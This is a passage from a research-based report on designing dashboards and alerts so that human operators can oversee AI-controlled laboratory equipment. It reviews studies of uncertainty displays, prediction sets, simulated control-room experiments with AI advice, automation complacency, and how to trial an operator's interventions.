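Readings that would not change any of these choices can go on a deeper page. For example, the model's average uncertainty over the whole search space helps someone reviewing the campaign, but not an operator deciding whether to flush the tube.

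### Four layers of detail

The top layer shows whether each of the operator's three machines is running, waiting or in a safe hold, and when it will next need a person. It also shows physical operation, uncertainty, progress and familiarity separately. An operator walking past should be able to understand it in a few seconds.

The next layer shows one campaign's progress line, its four plots, its control runs and any results on hold. Argonne's AI advisor works at this level. Dai and colleagues report that, in the polymer campaign, the advisor detected diminishing returns after 12 optimised runs and suggested replacing the Gaussian process with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. The team also tried continuing with the Gaussian process, and results kept declining. The advisor's display was useful because it showed both the problem and a possible fix.

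The third layer shows one run, with the requested and measured settings side by side and the yield next to the prediction the model made beforehand. The fourth holds the raw traces, chromatograms and command logs. Each mark on an upper layer should link directly to the evidence below it.

The dashboard also needs a map of the equipment. *UniLabOS* stores a laboratory both as a tree, which runs from room to bench, device, container and sample, and as a network of the tubes and robot paths that can move material. The tree helps the operator find a device, but the network is more useful during a leak or a blockage because it shows what lies downstream.

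### Two design traditions from industry

High-performance interface design is a reaction against control screens that looked like engineering drawings and were crowded with bright colours and bare numbers. Designers use a muted background and reserve strong colours for abnormal conditions. They show a reading on a scale with its normal range, next to a graph of its recent trend, and arrange the screens in levels from overview to detail. A tired operator can interpret a pointer well above a grey band marked "normal at this flow rate" more easily than the bare reading "4.6 bar". In one simulator trial, ethylene-plant operators handled upsets faster with such screens than with traditional ones.

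Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed ecological interface design to help operators handle faults that nobody anticipated. The designer identifies the physical laws and limits that govern a process and draws them on the screen, so that operators can see when a normal relation no longer holds.

In slow, smooth flow, for instance, the pressure needed to push liquid through a tube is proportional to the flow rate. If the clean reactor needs 3 bar at 1 millilitre a minute, it needs 6 bar at 2 millilitres a minute. On a plot of pressure against flow rate, normal operation lies on a straight line. When the optimiser raises the flow rate, the point showing the current reading moves along the line. When solid builds up in the tube, the point rises above the line, and a leak near the pumps moves it below. An operator can't tell a planned increase from a blockage using a pressure dial alone. The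 software would have to redraw the line for each temperature, because hot liquid is usually thinner.

In a 2002 review of experiments, Vicente found that ecological displays improved performance when people had to solve problems. Many of those experiments used simplified simulations, so the size of the benefit in a real laboratory is uncertain. The approach also depends on knowing the relevant law, and there is no such law for the yield of a new reaction.

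### Seven ways to show what the model doesn't know

Suppose the model predicts a yield of 72% for the next run, with a standard deviation of 6 points and errors that follow a bell curve. The best yield so far is 74%. The table shows seven ways to display this uncertainty and an easy way to misread each one. How often laboratory operators make these mistakes is unknown.

| Format | Example | Easy misreading |
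|---|---|---|
| Number | 72%, standard deviation 6 points | Taking 66% and 78% as limits, although about a third of results fall outside them |
| Interval | 90% interval: 62% to 82% | Treating every value inside as equally likely and every value outside as impossible |
| Band | Shading around a curve of yield against temperature | Taking a wider band to mean that the reaction is less stable, when the model may only lack data |
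| Sampled outcomes | 20 dots, each an equally likely yield, with 7 above 74% | Taking one dot as the forecast |
| Prediction set | "Air bubble or empty bottle" | Assuming that the causes are equally likely, or that no others exist |
| Verbal grade | "Fairly certain" | Supplying one's own number, which may differ from a colleague's |
| Flag | "Outside known range" | Reading the flag as "dangerous", or its absence as "correct" |

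The best format depends on the decision. Dots suit an operator estimating the chance that a run will set a record, because counting them gives roughly the right answer, 37%. An interval is better for judging whether a finished run was surprising. If the settings are far from any of the data, the dashboard should show a flag before either, since the numbers may be unreliable.

The flag needs to identify which range a run has left, because a laboratory has more than one. *Safe-SDL* recommends that builders declare an operational design domain, a set of conditions within which the laboratory can operate safely. Its definition can include temperature limits, incompatible chemicals and areas a robot must not enter. A run at 115 °C may be inside that domain but 20 °C hotter than any earlier run. A flag that reads "Beyond the model's data: hottest earlier run 95 °C" shows the operator which boundary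 the run has crossed and by how much.

The label on a familiarity score matters too. *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) describes an online study that showed participants such a score under the name "confidence score". When the score was high, they trusted medical predictions more and were more willing to make the right decision. That label would be misleading in the flow reactor, because an aged catalyst can make the prediction wrong even when the settings are entirely familiar. "Similarity to earlier runs" would be a better name.

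### Confidence that changes from case to case

Someone who knows only that a system is right 80% of the time can't tell which of its advice is wrong. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports a flight-simulator study of 30 instructor pilots who used an automated aid to detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half of them knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated indication of its confidence. Each pilot flew 28 approaches. Those who saw the updates had fewer icing-related stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work.

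That second result is especially relevant to a laboratory. An operator who purges a pump and sees no improvement should reconsider the diagnosis instead of purging again. A display that shows the system's confidence falling may prompt them to reconsider.

An earlier icing experiment, *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, compared two kinds of advice. A status display described the icing condition, and a command display showed the pilot what to do about it. Nine pilots used each, nine had no aid, and all 27 flew 20 simulated approaches. Accurate advice of either kind helped, but pilots given inaccurate advice did worse than those without an aid. The harm was greatest with command displays and in unfamiliar icing conditions.

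Sarter concludes from the experiment that status displays may be better in high-risk fields, including process control, unless the aid is perfectly reliable. For the reactor, that favours showing "pressure is rising at constant flow" over showing only "flush the tube". Both studies involved small groups of pilots who had to react quickly. A laboratory operator often has longer to check the evidence, which should make wrong advice less harmful. However, an operator who has just woken up may not use the extra time well.

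Making a number easier to understand may not be enough to improve how people use a system. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy. The analogies made the figure easier to understand, but did not necessarily lead people to rely on the system more appropriately or perform better with it.

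Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) argue in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* that a well-calibrated number is not always the best one to show. If people give advice too little weight, exaggerating its confidence might improve their decisions. This would be a poor policy for a laboratory dashboard, because operators also use the probabilities to set alert thresholds and to check intervals against past runs. Both uses fail if the numbers are adjusted to influence the reader.

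### Trials of prediction sets

A conformal prediction set lists the plausible answers, and it gets longer when the model is less sure. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people benefit from this change in length. The main experiment had 450 participants and three tasks: naming an object in a briefly shown photograph, identifying the emotion in an online comment, and classifying a name in a sentence. For each task, 50 people had no help, 50 always saw the model's three most likely answers, and 50 saw a conformal set. The two kinds of set contained the right answer about equally often.

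People with conformal sets were more accurate on all three tasks than people with three fixed suggestions, but not consistently faster. The differences in accuracy were medium-sized, between 0.4 and 0.7 standard deviations of the participants' scores. Smaller sets also seemed to work better. On the emotion task, accuracy was 59.1% with sets averaging 2.49 answers and 56.9% with sets averaging 2.77.

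These conditions were favourable because the test items resembled those used to calibrate the sets, and participants saw the right answer after each response, so they could learn how far to trust the model. On two of the three tasks, the model's top answer was still more accurate than the people who used its help.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each from a list of 1,000 possible labels. Twelve of the photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, which made them unlike the model's training images. Participants had either no help, the model's top answer, its top ten answers or a conformal set. The top answer and the top ten came with the model's confidence.

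On unfamiliar images that the model found easy, the single answer worked best, with 89.6% accuracy against 79.5% for conformal sets. The results were very different on the hard ones:

| Hard, unfamiliar images | No help | Top answer | Top ten | Conformal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller sets, averaging 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Larger sets, averaging 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

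The model's top answer was almost always wrong on these images, and people who saw it did worse than people with no help. Conformal sets avoided that harm, but when they averaged 91 labels, people who saw them did no better than people with no help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions might be better in such cases.

Each row is based on only ten images, so the exact percentages may not mean much. Even with the distortion, the sets still contained the right label for 90% of the hard images. A new solvent or a redesigned reactor could reduce that share considerably, and a list of causes that omits the real one might do as much harm as a confident wrong answer.

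*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) raises the more basic problem that the best way to use a prediction set is not well defined. If the display lists "air bubble, empty bottle, worn valve", the operator knows that the list usually contains the cause, but not which cause to check first. Ranking the causes and adding the quickest check for each would help. Cresswell and colleagues note that they tested only classification, so their trial does not directly support yield intervals.

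### People facing unfamiliar inputs

People might compensate for a model that is handling unfamiliar cases if they notice that the cases are unfamiliar. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested this on three tasks with 1,296 participants each. In two of the tasks, people predicted whether a defendant would break the law or the terms of release. In the third, they guessed someone's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. The conditions ranged from no help to interactive explanations, which let participants change the inputs and see how the prediction changed.

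On familiar cases, the AI alone beat people working with it in every condition. On unfamiliar cases the gap was smaller, but people with AI help never did significantly better than the AI alone. The gap narrowed partly because the AI became less accurate. On one of the defendant tasks, its accuracy fell from 68.4% to 55.0%, about the same as that of people without help.

Participants in both defendant tasks agreed with the AI less often on unfamiliar cases, which suggests that they sensed something was wrong. Participants in the biography task agreed slightly more often on unfamiliar cases, perhaps because the texts were too short for them to judge confidently. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) also found that people relied on a model more when the data were unfamiliar. Making people aware that the model's performance could differ between kinds of data reduced this overreliance,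 but letting them visualise the data and the model's performance did not seem to help.

The two studies differ on which way people lean, so a dashboard should not count on operators to notice unfamiliar conditions. Operators may get little feedback on the model's performance. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021) found that people in that position judge a model partly by how often it agrees with them. If an operator wrongly expects high temperatures to help and the model predicts the same, each can therefore reinforce the other's mistake.

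Explicit warnings worked better in *Warnings and Endorsements*, which studied people who corrected an AI's numerical predictions. Suppose a yield model is typically 2 points too high on familiar settings and 10 points too high on unfamiliar ones. An operator who subtracts 6 points every time will be 4 points off in both cases. Participants made this kind of mistake. Those who saw both familiar and unfamiliar cases gave answers more than twice as far from the best possible prediction as those who saw only one kind.

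Warnings on unfamiliar cases reduced this deviation by an average of 35%, endorsements on familiar cases by 28%, and both together by 49%. In a further experiment, the benefit held for cases just outside the training range, which matters because an optimiser often moves outwards in small steps. The reactor's dashboard could therefore flag unfamiliar settings and also label familiar ones, for example as "within the range of 43 earlier runs". It must not show this label when control runs have drifted.

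General warnings seem to be much weaker. *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* tested 878 Americans with jury experience on 50 past bail cases. Warnings about the limits of machine predictions changed participants' estimates and confidence but not their decisions, and did not make them better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend. The task differs from the yield-like predictions in *Warnings and Endorsements*, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, a permanent "AI predictions may be wrong" banner is unlikely to help an operator decide about run 13.

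### Does more information help?

A crowded display can slow people down and distract them. The results for larger conformal sets in both trials suggest this, although harder cases also tend to produce larger sets. A precise number or a confident explanation can also make weak advice look authoritative. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who saw the AI's predictions agreed with its mistakes more often than people who didn't.

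The AI's stated confidence may also affect how much effort people put into checking its work. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people reduced their effort when the AI was confident. They also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own information. Increasing the AI's stated confidence might correct this underweighting but reduce people's effort further. For an important result, such as a record yield, the dashboard could prompt the operator to judge the chromatogram before showing the model's assessment. This takes extra time, so it would be a nuisance on every run.

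Explanations have a mixed record. Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations, which made participants in the two defendant tasks more likely to find the AI's help useful but didn't improve accuracy. Participants took about 12 minutes with them instead of 7. They were also more likely to fixate on features such as age and race, so the explanations may have reinforced existing biases.

An explanation beside a laboratory alert is easier to justify when the operator can check it. For example, "Pressure is 2 bar higher than in earlier runs at this flow rate" is a claim about the reactor that the operator can confirm or reject from the trace, whereas "The temperature contributed 40% to this anomaly score" describes the model's arithmetic. An explanation that takes several minutes to explore belongs in a deeper layer of the dashboard.

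Ugarov, Gaduh and McGee (2026), in *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, found that people choosing between warning signals didn't fully account for the different losses caused by false alarms and misses. An alert should therefore state what the operator stands to lose by acting and by waiting. *Warning* (2026) argues that a warning can backfire when it draws attention to behaviour that is usually rewarding and rarely harmful. "Do not override the pressure limit" might remind an operator that overriding it is possible, and on most nights doing so would save the run. Where the harm would be serious, removing the option from the screen is safer than warning against it.

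### One alert, written twice

At 02:00, the flow reactor's pressure has been rising for two hours. The anomaly detector could send this:

> **Flow reactor, run 13. Anomaly score 0.93 (threshold 0.80).**

The operator would have to log in, find the unusual reading and work out how urgent it is. A fuller version might read:

> **Flow reactor pressure is likely to reach its 6-bar limit at about 03:00.**
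>
> **What changed:** Pressure has risen from 3 to 5 bar since midnight, with the flow steady at 1 ml/min. In 12 earlier runs at similar settings, it stayed between 2.8 and 3.2 bar.
>
> **Likely cause:** Solid is likely building up in the tube, but a sticking outlet valve would look similar. Neither is confirmed.
>
> **Time left:** About 60 minutes (forecast range 45 to 80).
>
> **Options:**
> - Flush with solvent now and resume if the pressure returns to normal. This loses run 13.
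> - Halve the flow rate. Pressure should drop to about 2.5 bar, but run 13 will no longer match its planned settings, and solid may build up faster.
> - Wait and watch the trend. If the pressure reaches 6 bar, the pumps will stop with reagents still in the tube.
>
> **If you do nothing:** At 02:30, or at 5.6 bar if that comes first, the reactor will flush and go into a safe hold until 08:00. This loses up to nine runs. If flushing raises the pressure to 6 bar, the pumps will stop.
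>
> **Data:** The last three yields are on hold and have not entered the model.

This is an illustration, not a tested design. The first line has to make sense alone, because a phone may show nothing else.

The message gives the time left as a range and mentions the earlier runs to show that the optimiser did not plan this rise. The default doesn't depend on the diagnosis being right, because the pressure cut-off still applies if the valve is stuck and flushing fails. The operator can also see that going back to sleep could lose up to nine runs, while flushing the tube now would lose one if the tube clears.

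## Whether operators intervene in time and correctly

The longer version of the 02:00 pressure message looks more useful than a bare anomaly score, but nobody has tested either on an operator. Nobody appears to have published a controlled trial of any dashboard in an AI-controlled laboratory, either. The closest evidence comes from simulated control rooms, much of it from one set of experiments with a simulated formaldehyde plant.

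### What to measure

In a simulator, researchers know when a fault began, so they can measure how long it takes for the first alarm to sound, for the operator to first touch a control, and for the system to return to normal. The operator's speed matters only relative to how long the fault takes to cause harm.

Judging whether operators intervene correctly requires two rates. The first is the share of real faults that they remedy in time, and the second is the share of sound runs that they interrupt (false interventions). The first rate means little without the second, because an operator who stopped every run would never miss a fault. Suppose an operator supervises 220 runs, of which 20 are faulty. They act on 18 of the faults but apply the right remedy in time to only 14, and they interrupt 10 of the 200 sound runs. Their rate of timely, correct intervention is 70%, and their rate of false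 intervention is 5%.

An operator can also do the right thing by luck or by copying advice, so researchers try to measure situation awareness separately. In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they freeze the simulation, blank the screens and ask questions such as "What is the pressure now?" and "What will it be in half an hour?" They then compare the answers with the truth. In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), they ask questions while the work continues and the screens stay visible. Researchers usually time the answers as well as check them, because a slow answer suggests that the operator had to look for the information.

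People can also rate their own awareness. The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) combines their ratings as understanding − (demand − supply), where demand is how much attention the situation required and supply is how much they had to give. These ratings are limited because people can't report what they failed to notice.

The usual tool for measuring workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. A low score isn't always good, because an operator who has stopped paying attention may also report a low workload.

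### The formaldehyde-plant experiments

*Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The plant has six sections and 80 possible alarms, some of them irrelevant. The operator works with three screens: an overview, a detailed diagram of one section, and a support display with the alarm list.

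The 92 participants were volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino, along with some doctoral candidates, professors and outsiders. Their average age was 25. They watched a five-minute video, trained for 30 to 45 minutes, and then handled three faults in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes each:

1. The automatic pressure control of the methanol tank fails, and the operator has to set the nitrogen flow by hand.
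2. The main nitrogen supply fails. The operator has to switch to a slow backup and meanwhile reduce the pump power, so that the tank loses pressure more slowly.
3. A temperature controller fails in the heat-recovery section and sets off a flood of alarms. Nobody can repair it from the control room, so the operator has to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague goes to fix it.

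All participants did the scenarios in this order, so the hardest came when they had the most practice but were most tired. The fixed order complicates comparisons between scenarios, though not between groups.

There were four groups of 23. The first had a plain white alarm list and procedures on paper. The second also had paper procedures, but its alarms were coloured yellow, orange or red by priority. The third had prioritised alarms and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had the same plus AI advice.

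*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes the two programs that produced the AI advice. The first, a network of probabilities and costs, detects a fault when readings contradict each other, for example when a control is on automatic but too little nitrogen is flowing. For the tank, it forecasts the next ten minutes and recommends the action with the best expected outcome. The second program, trained by trial and error, narrows a recommended range to one value. In the first scenario, the network recommended between 4 and 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour, and the second program chose 5.6. If its choice had fallen outside the range, the operator would have seen the range instead.

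### Results for each group

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, analysed 87 of the participants. In the tank scenarios, success meant that the pressure was recovering or normal at the end, without a shutdown. In the third scenario, it meant that the reactor never reached its highest temperature alarm. The team estimated the chance of success with two statistical models, a Bayesian network and a logistic regression:

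| Estimated chance of success | Group 1: plain alarms, paper | Group 2: prioritised alarms, paper | Group 3: prioritised alarms, screen | Group 4: as group 3, plus AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, network | 99% | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Scenario 1, regression | 94% | 96% | 96% | 97% |
| Scenario 2, network | 69% | 87% | 86% | 91% |
| Scenario 2, regression | 79% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Scenario 3, network | 22% | 52% | 36% | 31% |
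| Scenario 3, regression | 31% | 38% | 43% | 45% |

The models give conflicting results for the third scenario. In the network, prioritised alarms with paper procedures (group 2) worked best and the later additions made things worse, whereas in the regression each addition helped. The regression has a single coefficient for the group number, so it fits a steady trend from group 1 to group 4 and could hardly have ranked group 2 first. The network's ranking is therefore more informative, but it is still based on about 20 people per group.

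Direct comparisons of the error rates support a more cautious conclusion. Prioritising the alarms significantly reduced errors in the third scenario (p = 0.034), which had a flood of alarms, but not in the other two. Seven of the 31 tests comparing groups 1 and 2 were significant, when one or two would be expected by chance. Prioritisation therefore probably had some effect, but the result for errors alone could be due to chance. Group 1 also chose more accurate settings in the third scenario, which is hard to explain.

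Moving the procedures from paper to the screen changed little. In the first scenario, participants made their final adjustment sooner with the on-screen procedures. In the second, fewer did poorly, but fewer also reached the top performance class. In the third, the success rate fell from 52% to 36%, but this difference could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.56).

Adding AI advice made people faster in the tank scenarios and reduced the number of alarms. In the second scenario, it also improved their settings and made the consequences less serious. It did not significantly change the error rate in any scenario. However, each group had only 21 people, too few to detect a modest benefit. Confirming a rise in success from 86% to 91% would take roughly 630 people per group.

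### Faster reactions, but not in the hard case

Mietkiewicz and colleagues report timings for people with and without AI advice, apparently from groups 3 and 4. Reaction time runs from the start of the fault until the operator switches the affected control to manual, so it includes the time taken to detect, notice and diagnose the fault and to start acting.

| | Without AI advice | With AI advice | Significant? |
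|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1, reaction time | 276 seconds | 107 seconds | Yes |
| Scenario 2, reaction time | 267 seconds | 63 seconds | Yes |
| Scenario 3, reaction time | 190 seconds | 117 seconds | No |

The advice saved about three minutes in each tank scenario. Individual results varied widely. In the first scenario, the standard deviation with AI advice was 131 seconds, larger than the average.

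In the third scenario, the 2025 analysis by Amazu and colleagues defines "response time" as how long the operator kept the reactor under control, so longer is better. The earlier paper reports an average response time of 788 seconds without AI advice and 680 with it. If it used the same definition, people with AI advice lost control almost two minutes sooner on average, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.08).

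The advice may have helped less in the third scenario because it came from a more limited model. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found it infeasible to model the whole process for that scenario, so they built a smaller model for that fault alone. The scenario also required a phone call and a long period of careful adjustment, and faster diagnosis doesn't shorten either.

### Did AI advice lower workload?

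Mietkiewicz and colleagues report in their abstract that AI advice can improve performance and reduce cognitive workload, with some loss of situation awareness. The evidence for reduced workload is weaker than the abstract suggests. The overall NASA-TLX score did not differ between the groups, nor did mental demand, time pressure or effort. Only frustration was lower with AI advice (p between 0.02 and 0.04). If the six scales were independent, the probability of finding at least one such difference by chance would be about one in four.

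Average heart rate was also lower with AI advice, but the difference was borderline and the comparison covered 31 people. It is fair to conclude that the advice made the work less frustrating, but it is still unclear whether it also made the work less demanding.

### Why the papers disagree about awareness

The papers from this project report three different effects on situation awareness. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found lower SPAM scores with AI advice among 48 participants, but no difference on SART. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) report in the abstract of *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* that AI support increased awareness among 47 participants, probably many of the same people, in the same simulated plant.

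*Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) reveals a serious problem with the SPAM result. The observers asked people without AI advice which alarm needed checking first and why, but asked people with AI advice what the decision support system was about. The observers usually asked their questions around the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, but the AI group got its first question as early as the 2nd minute because the advice appeared sooner.

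A person asked about a suggestion two minutes into a session may well give a less detailed answer than one asked about an alarm after six minutes of searching, even if both understand the plant equally well. The observers also scored the answers from 1 to 5 and must have known which group each person was in. The lower scores could reflect lower awareness, differences in how it was tested, or both.

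Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest overreliance as the cause, because operators who follow advice learn less about the situation than those who work through a procedure. This explanation is plausible but fits poorly with what the observers saw. Many participants in the AI group preferred the ordinary on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when time was short.

The SART result is also inconclusive, because people filled in the questionnaire after each scenario, when they had a good idea of how it had gone. AI advice may well reduce awareness, as experiments in other fields suggest, but these papers don't establish that it does. Asking both groups the same questions at the same times would have been a much better test.

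### Which behaviours predict a correct response

The 2025 analysis also tested whether the Bayesian network could predict failures from ordinary control-room logs, without eye trackers or questionnaires. The network classified 89.5% of the test cases correctly. It predicted 78% of the failures, and 84% of its failure predictions were right.

The number of alarms was the best predictor of success, followed by the scenario. The number of alarms operators acknowledged and the number of section diagrams they opened improved the prediction slightly. Reaction time did not improve it, which is a reason for caution about judging a dashboard by speed alone. In the full regression, operators who opened more diagrams were more likely to succeed, although the researchers had expected heavy browsing to be a sign of poor awareness.

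By the network's own estimates, a rule that predicted success in the first two scenarios and failure in the third would be right about 82% of the time, so an accuracy of 89.5% is a modest improvement. A laboratory can't use that rule, because nobody knows in advance which fault will occur. The number of alarms is also partly a result of failure, since a plant that is getting out of control sets off more of them.

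The researchers counted alarms, acknowledgements and screens over whole sessions, so the model's predictions used data that are complete only at the end. A useful warning would have to come from the first few minutes, and the researchers did not test whether the model could predict from those minutes alone.

When the team added questionnaire scores to the regression, self-rated awareness strongly predicted success, high workload predicted failure, and SPAM scores dropped out of the model. But people who have just saved the reactor will tend to rate their understanding highly, so success may have caused the high ratings.

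*Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the logs, which are public and record whether operators accepted each recommendation. Other researchers could therefore check whether accepting the advice was associated with success without running a new experiment.

### What went wrong at the screen

Observers' notes reported by Amazu and colleagues help to explain the numbers. Some people in group 1 followed the wrong procedure because they couldn't tell which alarm was critical, and changed their approach only after it failed. Several people in the AI group didn't notice the suggestion immediately, and others skipped crucial steps while following it. People who tried to follow the AI and the on-screen procedure together stopped using the AI when the two seemed to conflict.

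One participant pressed the emergency shutdown button while trying to close a window; both buttons were blue. In the third scenario, the supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm and ignore the other alarms, but none managed to.

Some procedures also gave no exact waiting time after an adjustment, so participants were tempted to act again before the plant had responded. The same would happen in the flow reactor if a message read "flush the tube and monitor". A message such as "flush for 10 minutes, then check that the pressure is below 3.2 bar" would give the operator a reason to wait.

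Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators form their own judgement first and choose when to see the AI's suggestion. They didn't test this. It would probably protect awareness, but operators would also lose some of the three minutes that the advice saved.

### Overreliance, vigilance and the slow return

Evidence from other fields is more consistent about the risks of automation. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments that varied how much of a task was automated. With more automation, people did better in routine operation and usually had less work, but their situation awareness declined and they did worse when the automation failed.

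The drawbacks of automation were most likely to appear when it went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the flow reactor, that is the step from "solid is probably building up" to "flush the tube". In the aircraft-icing experiments, too, wrong commands did more harm than wrong status reports.

Operators are more likely to miss automation failures when the automation is reliable. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced Complacency*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do several flight-simulator tasks while an automated system monitored the engines. Participants detected about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. The problem disappeared when monitoring the system was their only task. The flow reactor's operator also looks after two other machines, so the multitask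 result is the relevant one.

Attention also fades when little happens. In Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s, people watched a clock hand for occasional double jumps and missed more of them after the first half hour. A laboratory shouldn't ask anyone to watch a campaign for hours while it is running normally. Alerts solve part of this problem, but an operator called back by one has to work out what has happened in the meantime.

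Operators can be slow to resume control from automation. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people a decision task with an expert system that later failed. After the failure, those who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked without it. They had perceived the basic facts about as well as the others, but understood them less. A short account of what has changed since the operator last looked, and what it probably means, may therefore be more useful to a returning operator than a list of current readings.

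Newer studies look at people supervising AI agents. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights. The agent could work well when the plan was good and people helped carry it out, but they easily misplaced their trust in plans that merely looked plausible. Approving a campaign plan at 18:00 carries the same risk, because a chemist may judge the plan by how sensible the text sounds.

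Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how programmers supervise its coding agent. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble. The data don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments. A programmer at a keyboard is also better placed to do that than a laboratory operator who is at home overnight.

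### How far this transfers to a laboratory

Mietkiewicz and colleagues count the simulator participants' lack of control-room experience as a limitation, but many laboratory operators are scientists who know the chemistry and have no control-room experience either.

Professional operators can benefit from better screens too. In the ethylene-plant trial mentioned earlier, Errington, Reising and Bullemer (2006) found that operators with the newer interface resolved upsets 41% faster and dealt successfully with 96% of them, compared with 70% with the traditional interface. The trial compared whole interfaces, so its results don't show which feature helped.

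The timescale differs much more. Three minutes are valuable when a methanol tank is losing pressure. In the flow-reactor leak, the pumps stop 20 minutes after the leak begins. Stopping them three minutes earlier would still be too late if the tray overflows after 15 minutes, and would not be needed to prevent an overflow at 30. Most of the delay at night comes from reaching the operator and finding the cause. The simulator experiments left out the delay in reaching the operator, since everyone was awake, seated and expecting trouble.

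Every session in these experiments contained a fault, so participants were right to expect one. The experiments therefore could not measure how often prioritised alarms or AI advice would lead people to interfere with a process that was working normally. In an AI-controlled laboratory, where the optimiser deliberately chooses unusual runs, unnecessary interventions may be as common as missed faults.

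Novel faults are the biggest obstacle to applying these results to laboratories. The plant had a written procedure for its alarms, and the AI's designers knew all three faults in advance. A laboratory that changes its chemistry every few months will meet faults that nobody has described. Prioritised alarms should carry over fairly well, since someone only has to decide which conditions are urgent. Step-by-step advice will carry over only for faults that recur, such as bubbles, leaks and blockages. For other faults, the operator needs the raw evidence and a way to hold the experiment in a safe state.

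### How to run the missing trial

Studies inside laboratories have not yet tested whether operators intervene in time and correctly. The Argonne campaign had an AI advisor but no comparison group, AutoLabs had one expert user, and the telerobotics study tested remote repair. A laboratory could properly test its dashboard first with replayed campaigns and then with live tests.

For the replay, developers take the logs of finished nights on the flow reactor, insert faults at known times, and play them back faster than real time. Each operator handles some nights with the present dashboard and others with the new one. The researchers assign the nights and the order at random, so that practice and difficulty don't favour either version. The set should include healthy nights, odd but harmless events, and at least one case of wrong advice:

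| Planted event | Correct response | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Solid slowly blocks the tube | Flush the tube or start a safe hold | Before 6 bar |
| Bubble turns an 85% yield into 40% | Hold the yield and repeat the run | Before the optimiser's next choice |
| New reagent lot is 10% weaker | Hold new results and check the lot | Within a day |
| Cap on the reagent ratio hides the best yields | Widen the range | Within two days |
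| Optimiser plans a run at 115 °C, within safe limits | Do nothing | None |
| Genuine record yield | Keep the result and repeat the run | Same day |
| Outlet valve sticks, but the software blames solid | Check the valve before relying on a flush | Before 6 bar |

The last row makes overreliance measurable. If the advice is always right, an operator who follows it blindly gets a perfect score.

A recording doesn't change in response to what the operator does, so once somebody flushes the tube, the logged pressure is no longer what the reactor would have produced. The simplest solution is to end the episode at the first intervention and score that intervention. To find out whether people recover from a wrong first attempt, the laboratory needs a simulator or a real reactor pumping coloured water.

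The main results should be the share of faults that the operator handled correctly before the deadline, and the number of false interventions per 100 healthy runs. Chemists who don't know which dashboard the operator used should score the responses against answers agreed in advance. Awareness questions must be the same for both dashboards and come at the same points in the replay. Asking them in only half of the episodes is safer, because they can draw attention to a fault.

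The trial need not be huge if the expected effect is large. Suppose operators handle 60% of faults correctly with the old dashboard and the laboratory hopes for 80% with the new one. Detecting that difference with 80% probability takes about 80 faults per dashboard if the cases are independent. If each operator handles eight faults per dashboard and their results are mildly correlated (0.1), the number rises by a factor of 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7, to about 136 faults per dashboard, or 17 operators. This estimate is cautious because each operator uses both dashboards, which allows comparisons within the same person. Few laboratories have 17 operators, so several would have to share the same recordings.

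Replays can't reproduce boredom or sleep. At a fault rate of 1%, eight faults would take 800 runs, or 22 days of reactor time, which is too long for any volunteer. A live stage can test how operators respond when they are bored or asleep. Once every two weeks on average, at a random time, the software shows the on-call operator a false pressure rise while the real reactor runs normally. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans.

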